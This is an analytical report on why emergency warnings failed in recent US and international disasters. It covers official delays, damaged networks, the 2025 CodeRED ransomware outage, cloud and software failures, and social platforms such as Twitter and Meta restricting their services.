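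The mistakes annoyed people, but it is less clear that they destroyed trust. In *From fire to fault*, Husker, Vaiciulyte and colleagues (2025) surveyed people about the alerts and found that the county-wide error had little effect on trust in wireless alerts. Trust was higher among people who had received more alerts. The unhappiest were those who had to evacuate but got an alert late or not at all. One resident told CBS News that she could no longer take official alerts at face value. The survey's conference abstract does not give the number of respondents, but the results are still better evidence about the public than one interview.

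### Did Watch Duty do better?

The nonprofit fire-tracking app Watch Duty alerted people to new fires faster than many official channels did. Its founder, John Mills, told the California Community Foundation that the first emergency dispatch for the Palisades Fire came at 10:30 a.m. and that the app sent its first alert two minutes later. By his organisation's count, 600,000 people downloaded the app within 24 hours.

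Officials also used Watch Duty, and PBS reported that its map was on the wall of Los Angeles's emergency operations centre. Husker and colleagues found that respondents trusted Watch Duty, which had a map that kept updating, more than any other channel in the questionnaire. A map shows details that a short wireless alert leaves out, such as how far away the fire is and whether the next neighbourhood has to leave.

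The app's staff can report a fire as soon as they have good evidence of one, which is easier than a county's job of deciding who must leave and managing the traffic that follows. The app reaches only people who have installed it, and it can show where a fire is burning but cannot itself order an evacuation.

The evidence so far supports the claim that Watch Duty gave many people earlier and clearer information than official alerts did. The speed of its first alert does not show that users left sooner than their neighbours. To test that, researchers would have to compare departure times for people with and without the app in the same streets. Facebook data, like that used in *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data*, may help to show when people left, but not what persuaded them to leave.

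### Hurricane Helene, 2024

Hurricane Helene came ashore in Florida on the night of 26 September 2024 and caused its worst flooding the next day, in the mountains of western North Carolina. The National Weather Service had warned the day before that the storm would be one of the most significant weather events there in the modern era. The forecast was good, but Hagerty notes that many people in hard-hit inland areas told reporters they had not received adequate alerts.

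Residents' complaints that they received no warning could have several causes. Mountains block phone signals even in good weather, and the flood cut power lines and fibre cables, which put most mobile towers in several counties out of service. Officials in some mountain counties also did not order people to leave before the water rose. A resident who heard nothing cannot know whether the county never sent an alert or the tower was already down. To find out, investigators would need to know when each county sent its messages and when each tower failed.

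Language was another barrier, because an alert does not help someone who cannot read it. The Rural Women's Health Project, a nonprofit in northern Florida, translated alerts for six counties before the storm and simplified official Spanish messages that people had found hard to understand.

Local radio filled much of the gap afterwards. Blue Ridge Public Radio in Asheville stayed on the air and carried county briefings, which people without power or a phone signal could hear in their cars. The broadcasts mostly helped survivors learn where to find water and which roads were open, and did little for people who had needed to leave before the flood.

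Satellite service also came late. In early October, more than a week after the flood, the FCC allowed SpaceX and T-Mobile to connect ordinary phones directly to SpaceX's satellites in the affected area, so that people could receive emergency alerts without a working tower. Graham describes the technology's use in Helene and in Hurricane Milton that October as limited trials, and notes that phones still could not generally receive alerts by satellite in 2026. Satellite service doesn't depend on local towers that can burn or flood, but its signals are weak and need a clear view of the sky, which is a problem in a narrow valley.

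### The Texas floods, July 2025

In the early hours of 4 July 2025 the Guadalupe River rose more than 20 feet in Kerr County, Texas. Floods across the state that week killed more than 130 people, including 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the river.

The federal part of the warning chain succeeded in sending alerts. The National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning for the county at 1:14 a.m., which triggered wireless alerts and went out on weather radio. At 4:03 it issued a flash flood emergency, its most urgent category. But coverage along the river was patchy, people were asleep, and campers did not have phones with them. Many residents also get frequent flood warnings, mostly for floods that never reach their homes.

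The county could have sent its own wireless alert through IPAWS, naming the places in danger and telling people to go to higher ground, but it did not. At 4:22 a.m., a firefighter asked a dispatcher to send a message through CodeRED, a service the county later lost. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. Some residents got a CodeRED message about an hour later, and others said theirs came after 10 a.m. The county's emergency management coordinator later told state legislators that he had been ill and asleep.

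CodeRED may have been slow to deliver some of those messages, so the company's role is not settled. But the request came more than three hours after the first federal warning. A faster vendor would have made little difference during those hours, because nobody with the authority to use the system was awake.

Downstream in Comfort, in neighbouring Kendall County, volunteer firefighters sounded the town's recently upgraded sirens, and no one there died. The sirens probably helped, but Comfort also had more time because the flood reached it later, so a comparison with Kerr County does not show how much difference the sirens made.

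### Hurricane Isaias, October 2026

Reports differ on how strong Hurricane Isaias was when it hit the Gulf Coast. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Tropical Cyclone Update* (2026) puts landfall near Destin, Florida, at about 8:30 p.m. on 9 October, with sustained winds of 105 miles per hour, which made it a Category 2 storm. Reuters' *Category 2 Hurricane Isaias makes landfall near Destin, Florida, NHC says* (2026) gave Category 3 before it was corrected, and News From The States' *Hurricane Isaias brings wind, water and destruction* (2026) gives winds of 110 miles per hour.

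*Hurricane Isaias* (Wulfeck, 2026) reports that Isaias had been a major hurricane, meaning Category 3 or higher, and weakened before landfall. This is a likely source of confusion, because a reader who saw an older headline could believe the storm was stronger than it was. The Hurricane Center's figure is the best of the three, though the agency estimated it during the storm and may revise it.

The day before landfall, Mike Evans, who runs emergency management in Mobile County, Alabama, told residents to get updates from a trusted source such as the National Weather Service (Duggins, 2026, *Alabama emergency manager urges residents not to use social media*). Forecasters then expected landfall anywhere from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to the western Florida panhandle, so a forecast reposted a few hours late could have drawn people's attention to the wrong stretch of coast.

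Evans's advice makes sense for forecasts, which the Weather Service publishes itself, but it works less well for questions about a particular road or shelter, which people on neighbourhood pages often answer before an agency does. The Weather Service also posts on social networks, so a resident who followed its account could have got the official forecast there.

Alabama was also still recruiting people for its opt-in alerts on the day the storm made landfall. Newsroom America's *Ivey Urges Alabamians to Stay Vigilant as Hurricane Isaias Nears* (2026) carried a reminder from Governor Kay Ivey to sign up by text message. The same announcement said Comcast had opened its Wi-Fi hotspots in three counties for free, including to non-customers. A company can widen access this way within hours, but the hotspots need electricity, and Isaias cut power to hundreds of thousands of homes and businesses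 across the Southeast.

### Is dependence on companies the main weakness?

In several of these disasters, officials issued warnings late or did not use some of their alert systems, which suggests that companies were not the main weakness. Paradise did not use wireless alerts, Maui did not sound its sirens, and Kerr County never sent a wireless alert of its own. In west Altadena, the evacuation order came hours after the first signs of fire.

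Older cases fit the same pattern. As wildfires approached Gatlinburg, Tennessee, in 2016, state and local officials spent 15 minutes discussing whether to send an evacuation order through the federal system, ProPublica reported. Mobile service and electricity then failed, so many people in the fire's path could not receive the order when it went out. More than a dozen people died. A few months later, when Coyote Creek flooded in San Jose, California, local officials did not use the federal system.

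Network failure and delay both hindered the warning in Gatlinburg. Towers failed, but an order sent 15 minutes sooner would have had a better chance of reaching phones. Delay is especially dangerous in a fire or flood because the hazard may destroy the communication channels while officials are still deciding. Stronger towers and faster decisions both leave more time to warn people before the network fails, so a county that has one needs less of the other.

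Local rules cause some delays. The head of one East Coast emergency department told Hagerty that she needs approval from elected officials, which can take hours, before sending a wireless alert. Soraya Sutherlin, who manages alerts for 15 cities in Los Angeles County, aims to send one within 15 minutes of learning about a disaster. Her 450 users must train every quarter or risk losing their accounts. FEMA requires one online course, mostly about operating the technology. Rob Dale, a deputy emergency manager in Ingham County, Michigan, said many people don't think about sending a message until they are in the middle of an emergency.

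Lack of money also limits which counties can send alerts. Graham reports that as many as a third of US counties cannot send wireless alerts themselves, and that 82 percent of emergency managers in a 2025 survey named lack of funds among their greatest challenges. Counties that cannot afford the software have a different problem from counties that depend on a vendor that fails.

The companies can still be blamed in part. Carriers own the towers and decide how much backup power to install and how quickly to report an outage. Officials also rely on tools that companies provide. The staff who sent the Kenneth Fire alert had drawn the right area, but the software let the alert go to ten million people without warning the staff. A platform can also choose to close a useful channel, as Meta did when it blocked news on Facebook in Canada during the 2023 wildfires.

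The companies' apparent share of the failures therefore depends on whether phone carriers are counted. Failures by alerting vendors and platforms explain few of the missed warnings, so these disasters give little support to a claim about those companies alone. The support is much stronger if the claim includes carriers, because lost mobile service mattered in nearly every case. Public ownership alone would not have solved that problem, since government-owned towers burn just as easily. Rules on backup power and outage reports might have helped more.

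Private services sometimes improved warnings. The Watch Duty app alerted people to the Palisades Fire within minutes, and local radio stations kept broadcasting after Hurricane Helene. A county that avoided every private channel would have lost both. Depending on a private service becomes dangerous when people have no other way to get the same information. In Los Angeles, many people had both the app and wireless alerts.

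These cases are also a skewed sample. Journalists and investigators study disasters in which many people die, and they look hardest at the officials in charge. If a vendor's system fails when there is no disaster, there are no deaths to investigate, even though the same fault during a fire could be deadly. The cases are good evidence of what went wrong on particular days, but not of how often each kind of failure occurs.

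### The failures sorted by cause

The table lists each failure separately, so one disaster can appear under several causes. It omits Isaias because the reports above describe conflicting figures and advice to the public, but no failed official alert.

| Cause | Disaster | What went wrong | How firm is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's system | Los Angeles, 2025 | Genasys software let a local alert go to the whole county | Strong |
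| Company's system | Los Angeles, 2025 | Phones repeated old alerts | Good that it happened; explanations differ |
| Company's conduct | Maui, 2023 | Carriers did not report outages to officials | An allegation in the county's lawsuit |
| Damaged networks or power | Gatlinburg, 2016 | Many people could not receive the order once it went out | Strong, but delay contributed |
| Damaged networks or power | Paradise, 2018 | Phone service failed later in the morning | Strong, but it does not explain the first missed alerts |
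| Damaged networks or power | Helene, 2024 | Most towers in several mountain counties stopped working | Strong; the number of alerts lost is unknown |
| Damaged networks or power | Los Angeles, 2025 | Some residents got no alert | Reviewers gave only possible causes |
| Low registration or failed contact | Paradise, 2018 | Two-thirds of residents had not registered, and many alerts did not connect | Strong |
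| Late or absent decision | Coyote Creek, 2017 | Officials did not use the federal system | Strong |
| Late or absent decision | Paradise, 2018 | Officials did not use wireless alerts | Good; technical faults may have contributed |
| Late or absent decision | Maui, 2023 | Officials did not sound the sirens | Strong |
| Late or absent decision | Los Angeles, 2025 | West Altadena got its order hours after the first signs of fire | The timing is clear; blame is disputed |
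| Late or absent decision | Texas, 2025 | Kerr County sent no wireless alert of its own | Strong |

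## What happens when an alerting vendor or cloud host fails?

In November 2025, criminals disabled CodeRED, one of the most widely used opt-in notification services in the United States. Counties across the country lost it for weeks, and many also could no longer send their own wireless alerts. In the notices they posted, counties described lost tools and makeshift substitutes, but none reported a disaster that happened without a warning. The attack therefore shows what a county loses when a large vendor fails, but not how many people a failure during a fire could harm.

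### The attack on CodeRED

INC Ransom, a criminal group that steals data and locks victims' files for money, said it entered the systems of OnSolve, CodeRED's maker, on 1 November and encrypted files there on 10 November, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Attack Disrupts Local Emergency Alert System Across US*. Government Technology's *Emergency Notification System Hit by Cyber Attack* reports that the company had not confirmed these dates. The second date fits KRTV's *CodeRED outage discovered before county-wide test*, which reports that police in Great Falls, Montana, found early on 10 November that they could not get into CodeRED. OnSolve's parent company, Crisis24, later said the attack had damaged the platform.

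The ransom talks are harder to reconstruct. Bitdefender's *CodeRED Emergency Alerts Disrupted Across US After Ransomware Breach* describes what appear to be fragments of the negotiation, posted by the attackers. The group first demanded $950,000 and then $450,000, while the company offered $100,000 and later $150,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System* says the group encrypted the files after the talks failed. If so, the company knew about the intruders before its customers lost the service. But this account comes from the attackers, who wanted to embarrass a company that had not paid them.

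Customers were slow to learn of the outage. Cascade County, which includes Great Falls, had planned a test alert for 12 November and asked residents to check their contact details beforehand. Residents who tried to log in found the site wasn't working. KRTV reports that county staff learned CodeRED was offline only when they contacted customer support. OnSolve publicly acknowledged a problem on 11 November and blamed "potential security vulnerabilities".

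The company contacted Weld County, Colorado, that same day but then did not answer the county's calls and emails, according to Weld County's *CodeRED Alert System offline; no impacts to 9-1-1* (2025). In Georgia, Habersham County staff discovered the failure in the week of 17 November, when they tried to run a routine test, and the company explained it on 21 November, according to the county's *CodeRED Emergency Notification System Outage Notice* (2025). The county had therefore gone about a week without knowing that its system was down. If a chemical spill had happened that week, staff would have discovered the problem only when they tried to send the alert.

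The attackers took residents' names, home and email addresses, phone numbers and passwords. Infosecurity Magazine reports that screenshots posted by the group appear to show passwords in plain text, which would mean OnSolve had not protected them properly. On 22 November the group listed OnSolve on its leak site, and four days later Crisis24 confirmed that data potentially linked to CodeRED was online. Beltrami County, Minnesota, told residents to break off any contact that claimed to come from CodeRED on the county's behalf. The advice was sensible because a stolen contact list could help someone send convincing fake warnings, but it also taught people to distrust a channel the county had used for 12 years.

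Crisis24 was already building a replacement, CodeRED by Crisis24, when the attack happened. It told customers in a letter that it had closed the old platform and would move everyone to the new one, which ran in a separate environment. But because of the damage, the backup data was current only to 31 March 2025, so anyone who had signed up in the seven months since then had to register again. In Kerr County, Texas, that would include anyone who signed up because of the July flood.

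The replacement was also limited at first. The Record's *Municipal emergency warning service offline after hackers steal user data* quotes the company as offering "only basic alert and notification capabilities" that used publicly available phone data. Weld County did not resume sending alerts through the company until mid-December (Weld County, *Crisis24 to serve as emergency notification system for residents*, 2025), five weeks after the shutdown.

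Some customers left CodeRED. Rowell (2025) reports in *County rescinds CodeRED contract due to weeklong outage* that Cascade County had agreed to pay $30,334.26 for three more years of service, starting on 14 November, and cancelled the day before. The county also turned down temporary access to the new platform, because staff would have had to re-import all their contacts into a system they had not vetted. Atchison County, Missouri, signed with Everbridge on 13 November, Farmer Publishing reported. After months of discussion, Weld County (2026) announced in April that it would stay and use the new CodeRED. It recommended that residents create new accounts, even though the company had moved the old ones across.

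### How many authorities lost CodeRED?

Nobody has published a reliable count of the customers affected by the CodeRED outage. CyberScoop's *Crisis24 shuts down emergency notification system in wake of ransomware attack* refers to "dozens" of agencies and jurisdictions. The Douglas County Sheriff's Office in Colorado says hundreds of agencies in its *Nationwide CodeRED Outage and Data Breach Update*. Other reports repeat the company's marketing figure of more than 10,000 communities, which is not a count of customers.

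The largest figure is a poor measure of how many authorities lost service. According to BG Independent News' *CodeRED reports nationwide system outage*, Wood County, Ohio, and 19 other jurisdictions inside the county used CodeRED. If the company counts each of them, one county adds 20 to the total. "Dozens" is probably too low, because reporters could most easily count agencies that had posted a notice.

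The most plausible estimate is that hundreds of agencies were affected, but it comes from a single sheriff's office that did not explain where it got the number. The geographic spread is clearer, with Infosecurity Magazine counting notices in 15 states. Adding Minnesota and Nebraska, where Beltrami and Stanton Counties lost service, to the states named by SecurityWeek, The Record and Government Technology gives a total of 19.

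FEMA could partly answer the question by publishing how many authorities it disconnected from its gateway, IPAWS. The agency did not respond to The Record's request for comment. The count would not include towns that used CodeRED only for calls and texts.

### Why wireless alerts stopped as well

When CodeRED failed, many of its customers lost both their opt-in service and their ability to send Wireless Emergency Alerts, because they used the same software to write both kinds of message. Without that shared dependency, a county that loses its opt-in service should still be able to reach phones with a Wireless Emergency Alert.

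FEMA then created a second obstacle for authorities that used CodeRED to write their alerts. On 13 November, City of Fort Worth's *Public Safety Notice* (2025) reported that IPAWS was disconnecting them. IPAWS recognises each authority by a digital certificate. In Nebraska, Stanton County EMA's *Local Wireless Emergency Alerts Are Unavailable* (2025) reports that FEMA called on 21 November to say it had suspended the certificate the county used with CodeRED and would reactivate it once the county moved to another platform. The county therefore had to wait for FEMA to restore its access even after buying new software.

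FEMA's caution was reasonable. An intruder with a county's certificate or login details might have been able to send a false evacuation order to every phone there, and the mistaken Los Angeles alert of January 2025 had shown how widely one wrong message could spread. No public evidence shows that the attackers stole any certificates, but FEMA could not have ruled that out in the first few days. However, its precautions left some counties unable to send real alerts.

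People still got National Weather Service alerts on their phones, such as tornado and flash flood warnings, because forecasters don't use CodeRED to send them. But they might have missed a county's order to evacuate particular streets because of a wildfire or gas leak. The Weather Service doesn't normally write those orders on its own initiative.

The national Emergency Alert System worked throughout the attack, but some of the authorities entitled to use it could not get a message into it. Several news outlets reported that the attack had not affected the system. Kobb (2025), in *Code Red*, a post to a mailing list about the system, rightly objected that this was probably incomplete, since local authorities used CodeRED to send messages to broadcasters and phones through IPAWS.

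Most agencies that lost access to IPAWS through CodeRED could ask someone else to send an alert. SCEMD, South Carolina's emergency management division, had lost that access too, but said that it and local agencies could still send alerts by other routes, including FEMA's technical support line. In North Carolina, 828newsNOW reported that the state or FEMA would handle requests from Buncombe County. Relaying alerts this way works, but it adds a phone call and another person to a step that may already take 20 minutes or more.

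The relay can also depend on the same vendor as the county. South Carolina's agency was a CodeRED customer, and Nebraska had supplied CodeRED to Stanton County for free. California was using CodeRED when it took over Los Angeles County's wireless alerts in January 2025. If the attack had come ten months earlier, it could have disabled the county's backup while fires were still burning.

### Why some counties coped better

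Five counties' notices show how differently the same failure could turn out.

| County | Could it send local wireless alerts? | What it planned to use instead of CodeRED |
|---|---|---|
| Beltrami, Minnesota | Only through the state, and more slowly | Broadcasters, its website and Facebook |
| Stanton, Nebraska | No | Sirens, local media, and deputies and fire crews |
| Kerr, Texas | It said it would rely on IPAWS, but not how | IPAWS and Weather Service alerts |
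| Weld, Colorado | Its notice does not say | A neighbouring county's alert system |
| Wheatland, Montana | It reported no disruption | CodeRED, which it kept using |

Beltrami and Stanton Counties both lost the software and their access to IPAWS. Beltrami County's *CodeRED Decommissioned* (2025) says the county could ask the state to send a wireless alert but had no way to phone residents. Stanton County's notice says it could not send local wireless alerts, and does not mention asking the state to send them. Perhaps Nebraska's state agency could not do so, or perhaps the emergency manager meant only that his own office could not send them. Stanton did have outdoor sirens, which can warn people who are outside but cannot tell them which road to take.

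Kerr County's *CodeRED emergency notification system experiencing outage* says the county would rely on IPAWS, and lists wireless alerts, broadcast messages and Weather Service warnings. It does not say whether county staff could write an alert themselves, had to ask the state, or were counting on the Weather Service. This matters because the county sent no wireless alert of its own during the July flood. KSAT's *CodeRED experiencing cyber incident resulting in service outage* (2025) reported the notice in late November, about two weeks after the shutdown.

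Weld County had a long-standing agreement that the neighboring Larimer Emergency Telephone Authority would send alerts to Weld's residents if Weld could not. Dispatchers in the two counties were in touch within days, while the vendor was still not answering. Residents could not sign up for CodeRED or get alerts in its app, but Weld staff could call someone who already knew what to do.

Wheatland and Golden Valley Counties' *CodeRED / Crisis24 System Update* (2025) says that neither of the neighbouring Montana counties had any disruption or breach and that both would continue with CodeRED. The report of no disruption contradicts Habersham County's statement that the outage hit every CodeRED customer in the country. Most likely, the two Montana counties were already on the new platform, which the attackers did not reach. Alternatively, nobody there may have tried to send an alert during the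 outage. The notice gives no reason, so it is not evidence that the counties planned better.

Sonoma County, California, had the most alternatives. It could reach IPAWS through neighbouring Napa County, send texts and emails through Nixle, and use a second vendor's product, Rave. Sonoma County (2025) said its ability to send alerts had "not been diminished". But the county also asked residents to sign up for Rave, which suggests that Rave did not automatically include everyone on the CodeRED list and that alerts may have reached fewer people.

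Having a second way to send alerts that did not use CodeRED, and staff who knew how to use it, helped most. Size and money explain little of what happened. Weld's agreement with Larimer County depended mainly on cooperation, and Cascade County's cancelled contract would have cost only about $10,000 a year.

### CrowdStrike and the Amazon outage

Emergency agencies also depend on companies that don't provide alerting services. CrowdStrike sells security software that organisations use to detect attacks on their computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that made Windows machines crash, then crash again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than one percent of all Windows computers.

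That small share included computers in emergency call centres. Alaska's state troopers said that many 911 centres in the state were not working correctly. In Phoenix, Arizona, the computerised dispatch system failed, and staff dispatched officers manually. Two call centres with different dispatch software could fail in the same minute because both used the same security product.

Amazon's cloud failed on 20 October 2025, three weeks before the CodeRED shutdown. Amazon attributes the failure to an error in the automated system that updates the internet address of one of its databases. The fault spread to other Amazon services that needed the database, and full recovery took about 15 hours. News outlets reported problems mainly at banks, games and messaging apps, including Signal.

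Amazon traced the fault to its Northern Virginia region, not to GovCloud, where IPAWS runs. But if a vendor ran its alert-writing software in that region, the software could have failed that day even though IPAWS was still able to accept messages.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large failures in the same week can have separate causes. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, faults hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (November 2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack.

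There may be an indirect connection. Organisations were hurrying to fix security flaws that AI tools had found, and a hurried fix can break something. The director of national intelligence gave this as the reason for the National Security Agency's outage, but Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. A single explanation therefore doesn't account for all of the week's outages, and they are weak evidence for a hidden shared dependency.

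In a smaller failure that month, a possible cyber incident in Vermont took CrossWind's Valcour dispatch system offline. DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026) reports that dispatchers switched to backup procedures and several police departments lost online reporting, but officials said 911 still worked. As in Phoenix, people who knew how to do the job without the software kept the service going. Staff can dispatch an ambulance by radio, but they have no manual way to send the same message to 50,000 phones.

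### Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey

A warning system can also fail while every part of it is running. Google operates its own earthquake alerts on Android phones. When many phones in one area start to shake, Google's servers estimate the earthquake's location and strength and alert phones further away, ideally some seconds before the worst shaking arrives. Google sends a loud "Take Action" alert, which sounds even on silenced phones, where it expects strong shaking, and a quieter "Be Aware" notification where it expects weaker shaking.

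A magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Turkey at 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023. Together with a second large earthquake that afternoon, it killed more than 55,000 people in Turkey and Syria. BBC News reported in 2025 that about ten million people could have received Google's loud alert for the first earthquake, some with up to 35 seconds' warning, but Google sent only 469 of these alerts. Around half a million people got a quieter notification that was unlikely to wake anyone.

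*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Allen et al., 2025), Google's later analysis, attributes this to the software's estimate of the first earthquake's magnitude, which was between 4.5 and 4.9. Each whole step on the magnitude scale stands for about 32 times more energy, so even the higher estimate understated the earthquake's energy by a factor of more than 20,000. An earthquake of magnitude 4.9 shakes only a small area strongly, so the software sent loud alerts only to that area.

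Google changed the software and reran it on data from the same earthquake. This time it produced ten million loud alerts and 67 million quieter ones, a large improvement. But a rerun is an easy test because the engineers already knew what had happened. It doesn't show how the software would handle the next very large earthquake, which may start differently.

Google describes the system as a supplement to official warnings, and any public agency would also find it hard to judge a huge earthquake from its first few seconds. But only Google had the records of what it sent. It had earlier told the BBC that the system performed well, and more than two years passed before the full figures came out. Outside checks on a provider's records matter more for missed alerts than for mistaken ones, because a county that sends a bad alert usually hears about it within minutes, while people who get no alert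 may never learn that they should have received one.

### South Korea's data-centre fire

Public ownership would not have prevented the worst of these problems. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, as workers were moving batteries away from the servers. The government first counted 647 online systems lost, then raised the total to 709. Many were still offline weeks later. People could phone the 119 emergency line, but Korean news reports said they could not contact it by text or video, which matters most to those who are deaf or cannot safely speak.

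OnSolve had a seven-month-old backup, but the South Korean government had none for an online drive where civil servants stored their work. The fire destroyed the drive, which officials had considered too large to copy.

In October 2022, a similar battery fire at a private data centre near Seoul had cut off KakaoTalk, the messaging app that most South Koreans use. Lawmakers responded with stricter rules for large private companies, but three years later the state's own data centre had a similar weakness. Both fires were so damaging because too much depended on one site, and that would have been true whoever owned the buildings.

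Ownership did affect what the public learned afterwards. South Korea's government published a count of its failed systems within days, corrected it, and reported on repairs as they progressed. More than a year after the CodeRED attack, no one has published the number of American authorities that lost the service, and the only detailed dates for the break-in come from the attackers.

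## What happens when a platform restricts or withdraws its service?

In April 2023 the National Weather Service lost the ability to post all its warnings automatically on Twitter, since renamed X, because the company had limited how many posts software could send. That August Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram across Canada, shortly before wildfires forced people to evacuate Yellowknife and parts of Kelowna. Neither case involved a technical failure, so engineers had nothing to repair. Twitter reversed its decision for public agencies within weeks, while Meta's block has lasted more than three years.

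### Twitter's limit on automated posts

The Weather Service began using Twitter for warnings in 2014. When a forecaster issued a tornado warning, software posted it through Twitter's API, which lets programs use the service without anyone typing. On 1 February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free use of the API, but the terms it set out in late March kept a free tier with a limit on posts. Weatherboy's *Twitter to Allow Automated Weather Alerts from Government Agencies for Free* (2023) puts the limit at 1,500 posts a month. Axios' *Twitter changes curbs automated Central Ohio weather alerts* (2023) puts it at 50 posts in any 24 hours. Both limits allow 1,500 posts over a 30-day month, but a daily limit is harder on a weather office, which can't save unused posts from quiet days for a storm.

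News reports put the cost of posting more at either $100 or $42,000 a month, because there were two different packages. The $42,000 price was for the cheapest Enterprise package, which covered 50 million posts and suited large businesses. The $100 price was for a Basic tier, which let an account send about 3,000 posts a month. Buying the Basic tier for each of its 122 local offices would have cost the Weather Service about $12,000 a month. The limit might still have been too low, because an office can issue thousands of updates, forecasts and warnings in a month.

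The limits affected the Weather Service in mid-April. Gizmodo's *Multiple National Weather Service accounts lost API access* (2023) counted at least five regional accounts that announced on 15 April that they could no longer post every warning automatically. The National Tsunami Warning Center posted a similar notice that weekend. Twitter restored the centre's access by 16 April, according to Gizmodo's *Twitter suspended, then unsuspended, API access for National Tsunami Warning account* (2023). The regional offices did not regain access. Susan Buchanan, a Weather Service spokesperson, told Axios that Twitter had said it would not exempt public alerts.

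On most days an office would not have reached 50 posts. Dean Iovino, a lead meteorologist at the Mount Holly office, which covers the Philadelphia area, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tornado, flood warnings might be delayed on Twitter* that his office had come close to 50 during a tornado outbreak two weeks earlier. He thought it would have gone well past that number when the remnants of Hurricane Ida struck in 2021. The automatic posts would therefore have run out during the worst storms, when forecasters had the least time to write posts themselves.

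Posting by hand is slow because someone has to copy the danger, the places and the expiry time from the warning, add a map and check the result. The same person may also be watching the radar and writing the next warning. Buchanan said posting by hand would take minutes for each warning, and an outbreak can produce dozens. A tornado moving at 40 miles per hour covers two miles in three minutes. The tsunami centre had another reason to automate, since its software could post before extra staff arrived.

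No one has shown that the limit caused anyone to miss a warning. Forecasters' warnings still went to phones, broadcasters and weather radio, and the agency called Twitter a "supplemental" service that people should not use as their main source. After nine years of automatic posts, some followers probably treated it as their main source anyway. Iovino said the agency had known from the start that it could not control Twitter and that relying on it heavily might cause trouble.

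On 2 May Twitter changed course and said verified government and publicly owned services could use the API free for weather alerts, transport updates and emergency notifications. The company would decide who counted as verified and which posts counted as critical. It is unclear whether every agency still has free access on those terms at the end of 2026. The promise was a company policy, which X, as Twitter is now called, could change again.

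### Australia, February 2021

On 18 February 2021, Facebook stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news in response to a bill that would have made it pay publishers. It also removed posts from pages unrelated to the dispute, including those of the Bureau of Meteorology and Western Australia's fire and emergency department. This happened during the Australian summer, when bushfires are common.

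Facebook restored many official pages within a day or so and said it had not meant to remove them. It said it had interpreted "news" broadly because the bill did not define the word clearly. News itself returned about a week after the block began, once the government had agreed to amend the bill. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported whistleblowers' claims that the company had deliberately made the block too broad to gain leverage. The company denied this. The motive makes little practical difference to a fire service that lost its page and had no part in the negotiations.

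### Canada, August 2023

Meta announced on 1 June 2023 that it would end news on its platforms in Canada because of the Online News Act, a law requiring Meta and Google to compensate news publishers. Meta began removing news on 1 August and finished by 9 August. The block covered foreign news outlets as well as Canadian ones. Google later won an exemption by agreeing to pay Canadian news outlets $100 million a year.

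A week later, officials ordered everyone to leave Yellowknife, a city of about 20,000 people in the Northwest Territories. The city's Facebook page was still visible, but staff could not use it to link to news coverage. Anchorage Daily News' *As wildfires spread, Canadian leaders ask Meta to reverse its news ban* (2023) reports that the city instead used the page to tell residents to search Google for the website of CPAC, a Canadian broadcaster. Kelsey Worth, an evacuee, told Agence France-Presse in a story carried by the South China Morning Post that verifiable information was "insanely difficult" to find.

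Politicians and journalists asked Meta to lift its block on news in Canada. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau accused the company of putting profit ahead of safety. Ollie Williams, who runs Cabin Radio in the Northwest Territories, called the block "stupid and dangerous" and suggested lifting it temporarily, according to eNCA's *Meta faces backlash over Canada news block as wildfires rage*. Catherine Tait, president of the public broadcaster CBC, wrote to Meta with a similar request.

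In its reply to Tait on 23 August, Meta did not agree to lift the block. It said people could still get information on its platforms from government agencies, emergency services and charities, and could go directly to news websites. It had also switched on Safety Check, a Facebook feature that lets people in a disaster tell others they are safe and ask for help. More than 65,000 people had marked themselves safe in the Yellowknife and Kelowna fires, and about 750,000 had visited the two crisis pages.

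Those numbers show that many people used the crisis pages, but not what they learned there. Many visitors must have been relatives or onlookers elsewhere, because 750,000 is far more than the combined population of Yellowknife and the Kelowna area. Meta was right that official pages stayed up, as the experience of Kakisa, a small community in the Northwest Territories, shows. In a letter to the territory's commissioner, Margaret Thom, the Dene Nation (2024) recounted that Kakisa's chief and residents learned of their evacuation order from a government Facebook post. Although the page was open, they saw the post days late, which the letter blames on a communications blackout caused by the fires and evacuations.

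Official pages are also a poor substitute for reporters when an agency is late or wrong. A local newsroom can ask why a road is closed when the city says it is open, or notice that two agencies gave different instructions. Residents had to leave Facebook to find that reporting or rely on someone to copy it for them.

### How much reach did news outlets lose?

News outlets lost most of their audience on Meta's platforms. *When journalism is turned off* (Parker, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared average activity before and after Meta's news block, using Facebook posts from June to December 2023. Engagement (reactions, comments and shares) fell by about 64 percent on national outlets' pages and 85 percent on local ones. Almost half of the local outlets had stopped posting on Facebook within four months. The team, from the Media Ecosystem Observatory at McGill University and the University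 of Toronto, was already gathering Facebook data when the block began, so it did not have to reconstruct the earlier figures (*Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch*, 2025).

The researchers found no drop in posts or reactions in 589 political and community Facebook groups after the block. Some members got around it by posting screenshots of news articles. In a smaller sample of groups, posts with these screenshots rose from about 19 a week to 68, while posts with links to Canadian news fell by about 192 a week. The screenshots drew as many reactions in total as the links had. During a fire, however, a reader can't tell from a screenshot whether an evacuation order is still in force, because the image doesn't change when the article does and may leave out the time of publication.

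A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) compared late May and June of 2024 with the same weeks of 2023. Canadian outlets had lost 85 percent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram and 43 percent across five social networks. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 no longer posted on any of the five.

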